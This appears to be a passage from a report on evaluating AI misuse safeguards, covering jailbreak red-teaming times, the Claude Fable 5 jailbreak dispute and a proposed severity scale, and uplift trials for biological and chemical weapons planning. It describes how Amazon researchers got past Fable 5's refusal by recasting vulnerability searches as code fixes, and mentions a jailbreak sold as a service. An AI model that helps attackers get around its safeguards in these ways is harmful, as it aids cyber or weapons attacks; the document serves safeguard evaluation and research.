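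The time each person spent may matter more than the total. Nobody finished the public challenge in less than 33 hours, while the average active tester in the closed test spent about 26, so many probably stopped before they had a realistic chance. A group of 472 people working ten hours each would probably be less of a threat than 47 people working 100 hours each, though the totals are almost the same. Sharma and colleagues' total of 4,720 hours is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, partly because they calibrated it using participants' own reports.

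The systems were different too. A product that refused 44% of ordinary traffic would be unusable, so Anthropic developed more permissive classifiers. On a sample of real conversations, a version for chemical weapons increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The public challenge was also about chemical weapons and probably used classifiers closer to this version, which would have given participants an easier target.

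The rules also favoured the public, who could keep improving an answer until the grader accepted it and could change their approach between questions. In the closed test, a single report had to answer all ten questions.

Since Anthropic changed the people, system, questions and rules together, we can't tell from the results how much each change mattered. I suspect the classifiers and the feedback mattered more than the number of participants, which less than doubled by the available counts. Anthropic could have found out by asking some of the original testers to attack the later system under the old rules. It did at least use a wider range of testers for the next generation of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI, government institutes in the UK and US, and testers recruited through HackerOne for red teaming various versions.

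### How long the UK institute takes

The AI Security Institute has spent years looking for universal jailbreaks in leading models, and has found one in every system it has tested. It reports how much expert time each one took to find, which makes its results some of the best evidence of how safeguards have changed.

The institute's best-known comparison is between two systems released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse, and the second took more than seven hours. In a more recent test on cyberattacks, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. According to Penligent, a security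 vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes, using a known attack |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
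| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Hours, for some of the attacks |

The roughly 40-fold increase between the first two rows is partly because the institute's experts reused a jailbreak that was already public for the first system but had to invent one for the second. If they had posted the new jailbreak online, the next person might have needed only minutes, at least until the developer blocked it. A developer therefore can't assume that every later attacker will need seven hours.

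The last two rows also don't show that progress has stopped, because they cover a different type of misuse. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. By that standard, six hours for cyberattacks may be a considerable improvement. Jailbreak times also depend on the developer. The institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours to jailbreak others.

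The institute's experts have also become more skilled. Davies calls time a rough measure and says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. An attack that took the team seven hours in 2025 might have taken it much longer two years earlier, so the figures may understate how much safeguards have improved. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but it hasn't published a ratio for converting one time into the other.

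### New kinds of attack

Each of these extrapolations assumes that future attackers will use more of the same methods, or better versions of them. A new class of attack can suddenly make a forecast wrong, even if the curve fits the old data well.

An early version of GPT-Red found one such class. The attacks' success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, although OpenAI had already trained that model to resist attempts to override its instructions. Someone extrapolating from GPT-5.1's resistance to older attacks would have had no reason to expect this. After OpenAI trained its models against the new attacks, the attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's automated method for generating universal jailbreaks is another reason for caution.

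A larger team using one approach may still miss attacks that another approach would find. Panfilov and colleagues note that people often miss strange but effective inputs that automated searches find, and that some successful human strategies don't emerge from automated searches. Some of those human strategies, once discovered, work on many models. Adding a different kind of tester may therefore be better than doubling the number of existing ones.

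Developers can get some idea of how badly a new class of attack might affect their safeguards by leaving known classes out of training. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, holding back whole scenarios and types of attack. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets, compared with more than 99.9% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI chose strong attacks for some of the held-back sets, so novelty doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI also already knew about all of these attacks, which may make them easier to resist than attacks nobody has thought of yet.

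## Judging what a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

When someone finds a new way past the safeguards, the developer has to decide how much harm it could do. Some jailbreaks get only one mildly forbidden answer out of a model. Others would let an unskilled person ask many questions about weapons and get answers as good as an expert's. A red-team report that counts each of these as one success is not much help to anyone deciding whether to keep a model online.

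### Breadth, quality and reuse

A jailbreak is worth more if it works on many requests. Someone planning a weapon may not know in advance which questions will come up, and reworking the method for each one would take more effort to get past the safeguards.

The quality of the answers matters just as much, especially in a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a wrong answer at any of them ruins it. With a model that is right 98% of the time, an attacker has about a 67% chance of completing all 20 steps (0.98^20). If the jailbreak lowers accuracy to 90%, the chance falls to about 12%. A novice might not notice the difference, because each answer looks plausible and only about two are wrong. Real attackers could recover some of the loss by repeating questions or checking answers against a textbook.

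Most tests are poor at detecting this kind of damage. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that the usual methods label each reply "yes" or "no" and do not measure how harmful it is. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a harmful question into smaller, weighted ones, scoring each answer separately and combining the scores. A reply that covers the background well but gets the one difficult step wrong would then score low, even though its length and confidence might impress a judge who read it as a whole.

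Anthropic relies on this loss of quality when it argues that its biological safeguards work, but it has published little evidence of the loss. Its February 2026 report describes it as "often very significant" in one place and only sometimes substantial in another. Both statements rest on what Anthropic calls limited testing, and the public version of the report gives no figures.

A jailbreak is also worth more if other people can use it without understanding it. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, reports that a hacker turned a way around Claude's restrictions into a commercial service for attacks, and that cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading it. Advertising is risky for the seller, though, because the model's developer can see the advertisement.

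### Weeks of guidance or one long session

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need help for weeks or months. Its February report calls a universal jailbreak "highly effective" if it also keeps the answers specific, detailed and correct, and treats both breadth and quality as matters of degree. Anthropic worries less about methods that work only briefly or make the model much less capable.

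On this assumption, slow safeguards are useful. If the developer patches a jailbreak after a day or bans the account after a week, the attacker loses help partway through the project and has to look for another way to get it.

Anthropic says it cannot judge confidently whether a plan from a single session would be enough, but it thinks attackers with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from continued help.

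If an attacker needs only one session, patching and bans lose much of their value. Suppose highly effective public jailbreaks were available on one day in ten, which is within the range Anthropic predicted. An attacker would then have help on about six days of a two-month project. One who needed only a single session could wait for any of those days, save the answers, and would not need to log in again. Narrow jailbreaks would also matter more, since a plan for one weapon needs answers only about that weapon.

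Some protection would remain, because Anthropic's classifiers try to block short requests as well as long projects, and a jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse would also make the plan worse. In Anthropic's trial, everyone who spent two days writing a plan with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 made critical errors. But that model dates from May 2025, and a more capable one could let an attacker complete more of the project in one session.

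Reviewing old conversations would also become more useful, because the attacker would still have months of laboratory work to do, giving the police time to act. By February, however, Anthropic had given such reviews less priority because they had not produced enough that it could act on.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

In computer crime, one answer can be enough for an attacker. An answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software, with code to exploit it, could be worth more than months of general advice. The most public dispute so far about the value of a jailbreak concerned this kind of harm.

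On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that participants in an outside bug bounty had tested the model for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic put total testing at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff.

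Someone claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes a claim of this kind to Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker.

The more consequential finding came from Amazon. Its researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Willison (2026) quotes this account from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed parts of Amazon's report.

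On Friday 12 June, the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender of the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the government's letter arrived.

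Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The article also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had.

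A source at Anthropic told Axios that Amodei and others spoke to the administration after learning that it would impose the controls. According to the source, they told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple and did not expose a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

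Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

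### What counted as a failure

The red teaming before launch is consistent with Amazon's report. The red teams looked for a universal jailbreak and found none, while Amazon found a narrow one. Anthropic had said at release that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak was a failure. According to Sacks, the government treated it as a failure that Anthropic had to fix to keep the model online. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what an attacker would gain, and concluded that nobody had shown it gave any help beyond what other models already gave. Anthropic also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop all new releases of leading models.

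Anthropic is probably right about that. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A rule that a model must be withdrawn after one successful bypass would therefore eventually apply to every model. But a developer needs to know how hard it is for a particular attacker to find a successful prompt, and the proof doesn't establish that.

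Fable 5's design also made minor jailbreaks more likely. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that it believed were harmless, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that only unblocks requests within the margin has beaten the classifier but produced nothing dangerous. A test that counts every bypass will make a developer with a wide margin look worse than one that never blocked those requests.

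Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the margin, as routine defensive work. For the search for flaws, this fits the more detailed rules that Anthropic published in July, which treat searching for flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. But the same rules list exploit development as high-risk and say that Anthropic blocks models from generating exploits automatically. The one exploit demonstration therefore seems to count as high-risk, even if it was worthless to an attacker. The same script can test a repair or attack an unrepaired system, so its purpose is hard to judge from the output.

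The comparison with weaker models is also inconclusive, because Amazon's researchers chose flaws that may have been easy to find. The flaws were already public or planted by the researchers, which is fine for testing whether a classifier blocks a request. But if they were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, regardless of how much of Fable 5's ability the jailbreak had unlocked. A better test would use the same technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. The jailbreak would be serious if Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on that test, and Anthropic's reply would be much stronger if Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8. Neither of Anthropic's two statements reports such a test.

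### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws.

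The scale has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. CJS-0 is for findings that are only informational, and the four levels above it stand for low, medium, high and critical severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor reaches a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
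| Breadth | How many targets and tasks does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

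The first axis concerns skill at computer attacks and the third concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Poor answers reduce the score for capability gain. If only some of the model's outputs work and only an expert can tell which, the attacker still needs the judgement the model was supposed to replace.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

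Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, so the capability gain is large. The jailbreak would still get no points for breadth if it worked on only one vulnerability. If the total seemed too low, the assessor could raise it, because the listed reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

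In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell again. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, and only the tools available to everyone else differ.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's other examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0. Few people would dispute either rating, but Amazon's finding is a harder case. It would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

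#### What the assessor has to decide

Scoring capability gain needs the most judgement, because the assessor has to choose which tools to compare the model with and which tasks to try. These choices can decide the whole rating, since a zero on capability gain ends the scoring. The power to raise a level is a useful precaution, but it applies only if the jailbreak scores above zero on this first axis.

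Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same level. One might give experts a powerful new ability but take months to find, while another gives slight help to anyone who can copy a prompt. Expected harm is closer to the product of how much a jailbreak helps each attacker and how many attackers can use it. A sum overstates the harm when nobody else knows the technique, but it may understate the harm from a jailbreak that scores high on every axis. This is presumably why Anthropic wants each level to stand for several times more harm than the one below.

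Ratings also go out of date quickly. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability until someone posts it, then immediately gets the full score. Capability gain tends to fall as other models improve. A developer would need to rescore its unresolved jailbreaks whenever their discoverability or capability gain changes.

#### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber, a computer security newsletter, calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness, because it grades how bad a flaw could be in theory. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. US federal agencies have since moved to a method that accounts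 for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

The newsletter also objects that the companies whose models are being graded would own the grading system. It favours an independent owner such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author has a stake in this, as a founding member of that project, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November. That did not remove the conflict, because the forum is the leading developers' own industry body.

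Outsiders already complain that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even an established testing organisation finds that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported one researcher's complaint that a jailbreak he had described in July still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his emails. Anthropic may have judged the jailbreak minor, but without an outside assessor, the researcher has nobody to appeal to.

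### When every developer can say "available elsewhere"

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that attackers could get the same help from other models. If the facts are right, this is a sound reason not to withdraw the model. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available when Fable 5 went offline, and Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws without any jailbreak. The withdrawal would therefore have barely hindered attackers, but it took a good tool away from people using Fable 5 to repair software.

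The argument that a model adds no risk when similar models are available is much weaker as a defence of the whole industry. If four companies have equally capable models, any of which would raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4%, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing as long as the other three are available. Together the models add three percentage points, and none of the companies accepts responsibility for the increase.

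The baseline for this comparison also shifts with each release. If every new model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one already available, and each developer considers 10% too little to matter, attackers will have about 2.6 times as much help after ten releases. OpenAI's policy for biological and chemical risks avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. But with a fixed date, a developer may end up blocking help that anyone can now get from a free program. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

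The problem is worst when one technique works on many models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a bug bounty programme, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more companies' models. On the CJS scale, an assessor could instead give such a jailbreak a lower score, by counting each jailbroken model as an existing tool when scoring the next one. Every developer would then report a CJS-0 jailbreak, although attackers had gained access to all the models at once. To prevent this, assessors could compare a model only with the help that other models give without a jailbreak.

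But that rule would ignore help that attackers can actually get. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of reliably breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, about 1% of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. Someone refused by Fable 5 could pay to break one of those models instead. In response, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every developer, made up of defences that some of them already use. If the companies with the weakest safeguards adopted it, help that one model refuses would less often be available from another.

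Anthropic's own risk report shows how to separate the two uses of the argument. For biological and chemical weapons, it separately assesses the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models, and the risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards. Availability elsewhere can lower only the first risk. For Fable 5, the assessment of the second risk would have to rest on Anthropic's other argument, that finding ordinary flaws helps defenders more than attackers even when everyone can do it. Security researchers have long held this view about finding and responsibly disclosing flaws, and the US government has said much the same, but the argument does not extend to instructions for building a biological weapon.

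It also matters whether the other source can be taken away. OpenAI can patch or withdraw GPT-5.5, and attackers who relied on it would then have to look elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a family of open-weight models, which people can keep on their own computers for good. A developer that points to a model nobody can withdraw has a much better case than one that points to a competitor's unpatched jailbreak.

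## Measuring how much a model helps people: uplift studies

Whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. Red teamers can't measure this because their work ends once the model has answered. In an uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare their results.

### How an uplift study works

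Uplift studies take their design from medical trials. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model, such as science students who have rarely worked in a laboratory, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If people could choose, those who picked the model might do better because they were more determined or better with computers. The control group can normally use the internet, since an attacker would have it anyway. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers for the control group.

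Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they either ask for a written plan, which experts can grade, or set a harmless practical task that needs similar skills. Graders should not know which group produced the work, because they may expect the people with the model to do better. If the time limit is too short, almost everyone fails, and researchers learn little about people who would have kept going.

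Developers usually give participants a model without safeguards, because refusals would hide some of its ability. These trials therefore measure how much help the safeguards need to block, but not whether the safeguards succeed in blocking it. An attacker using a jailbreak would probably get less help than the participants did, because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

Early trials found little evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment by the research organisation RAND in which attack plans written with AI models were not significantly better than plans written with the internet alone. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in early 2024, found gains too small to be conclusive. Both trials tested models that are now several generations old.

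### Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial

Anthropic's own trial gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported these results in February 2026:

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
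|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times as the threshold for its stronger protections, and Opus 4's measured uplift was below it. However, the stated range for Opus 4 is 50% to 76%. Dividing both ends by the control group's 25% gives an uplift of 2.0 to 3.0 times, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.1 times, which is clearly below. Consistent with these ranges, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections as a precaution but did not apply them to Sonnet 4.

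The real uncertainty is larger, because the control score is also an estimate. If the control group had scored 22%, the same Opus 4 plans would have shown an uplift of 2.9 times, which is above the threshold.

A ratio also becomes harder to raise as the control group improves. Once people with only the internet score more than about 36%, the group with the model can't reach 2.8 times that score, even with perfect plans. If a developer keeps the same threshold while public information improves, it could become impossible for any model to fail the test.

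The score is a share of the points on a rubric, so 2.53 times the score does not mean 2.53 times the chance of making a weapon. Everyone in the Opus 4 group made critical errors, and none of their plans would have worked as written. The trial is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence of how much it increased anyone's chance of success, which a developer needs for a risk estimate.

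### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

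Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

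Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells* | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA* | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus* | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (*) | 5% | 7% |

The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI models and five without achieved it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

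The trial was too small for such a hard task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but poor evidence that the models gave no help.

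Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells tended to do so sooner. The stage results are not independent, because anyone who fails an early stage of a task also misses the later ones. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis.

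For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates that novices with AI succeed between 0.69 and 2.35 times as often as those without it. If 6.6% succeed without AI, the top of that range would mean about 15.5% succeed with it, or about nine more successes for every hundred people who try. A developer worried about mass casualties could reasonably consider that a large increase, even though the ratio is modest.

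*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, argues that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power in these studies and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful. They showed, for instance, that 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though photographs might have helped a model spot what was going wrong. But a developer deciding whether a model needs expensive safeguards needs to know how much more often novices succeed with its help, and detailed descriptions of ten people can't measure that.

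### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest questions. Ten people without science backgrounds answered many short questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each, with or without the models.

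Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of scores exaggerates the difference. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. That is still a big improvement, though the assisted novices got most questions wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices' higher score less impressive. The result for short questions also depends heavily on the ten people who answered most of them.

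AI did not help on one of the long tasks. Novices designing a virology procedure scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the model's main advantage, which was finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, a model helps people less when they already have a good source, and a control group that has to search from scratch will make the model look more useful.

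Unlike most developers, Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. They found no sign that 89.6% of participants with AI had difficulty with the safeguards, and conclude that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a developer might be happy for its model to answer, and the models mostly lacked the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4. The study shows that safeguards did not stop people from getting help with advanced biology, but it did not test whether they would stop someone asking for help with a weapon.

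Models working alone often outscore the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some novices probably overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. A trial with average users can therefore understate how much the same model would help someone skilled at using it.

### Can text teach laboratory skill?

Both studies tested novices with many of the same models from mid-2025, but the models helped far more with work at a computer than in a laboratory. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the largest gain on any task was in growing cells, with an odds ratio of about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study. One possible reason is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy or how to avoid contaminating a sample.

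If tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, a model can give a beginner all the information in the textbooks and still be of little use. Some of Active Site's results fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

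Another result from the same trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that beginners are helpless without a teacher. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols. Those with Claude did no better than the others, but both groups did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle much.

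Many of Active Site's participants failed at assembling DNA, which takes a lot of planning as well as manual skill. They had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. A better model could fix this without teaching anyone a physical skill. To the extent that beginners fail for lack of correct written advice, their success rates should rise as models improve, and the trial's modest effect will become out of date.

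There is some evidence that models have improved at this kind of advice. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a DNA assembly procedure 79 times more efficient. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that scientists tested each version in the laboratory and gave GPT-5 the results, which it used to suggest further changes. Written advice can clearly improve laboratory work when trained people follow it. However, the experiment included no novices, and making a working procedure more efficient is a different problem from getting a beginner's first attempt to work.

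#### From a written plan to a working experiment

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to connect written plans to practical results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score, because a protocol that satisfies a grader can still fail in the laboratory, though writing a feasible protocol is still easier than carrying it out.

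A plan with a fatal mistake will fail unless somebody corrects it, so plan quality must matter to some extent. How much it matters depends on how often people with good plans fail anyway. To measure this, researchers could have a skilled technician follow plans from both groups, which would isolate the effect of the plan. They could also have novices follow an expert's plan, which would isolate the novices' practical skill. If novices usually failed with the expert's plan, developers could worry less about a model that only writes good plans.

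### The trials behind Claude Mythos

As its models improved, Anthropic began testing people with much more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons and asked them to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail:

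| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 failures notable, but none of them reached that level, and the best protocol had two failures. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would still be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

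These groups are small enough for odd results to appear. People using Opus 4.6 made an average of one more critical failure than those using the older Opus 4.5. This might be chance, or it might be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either way, the drop of 2.3 failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is less certain than it looks. Mythos Preview also did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the trial may be measuring what the model can do more than what people can do with its help.

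How much an attacker benefits from a protocol with fewer failures depends on how well they can find and fix the remaining ones. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of noticing and fixing each failure, independently of the others. A protocol with six failures then has a 1.6% chance of ending up free of them (0.5^6), and a protocol with four has a 6.3% chance (0.5^4), so the better protocol makes success about four times as likely. For an expert who has a 90% chance of fixing each failure, the chances are 53% and 66%, which is a much smaller relative improvement but a larger one in percentage points. Estimating uplift from the average number of failures therefore requires knowing who will use the protocol.

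Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to Claude Mythos 5, a later model, and three others only the internet, then asked them all to work on new chemical agents. The people with the model did significantly better, and graders mostly rated the uplift as moderate. The control group had only three people, so one unusually weak or strong chemist would make up a third of it.

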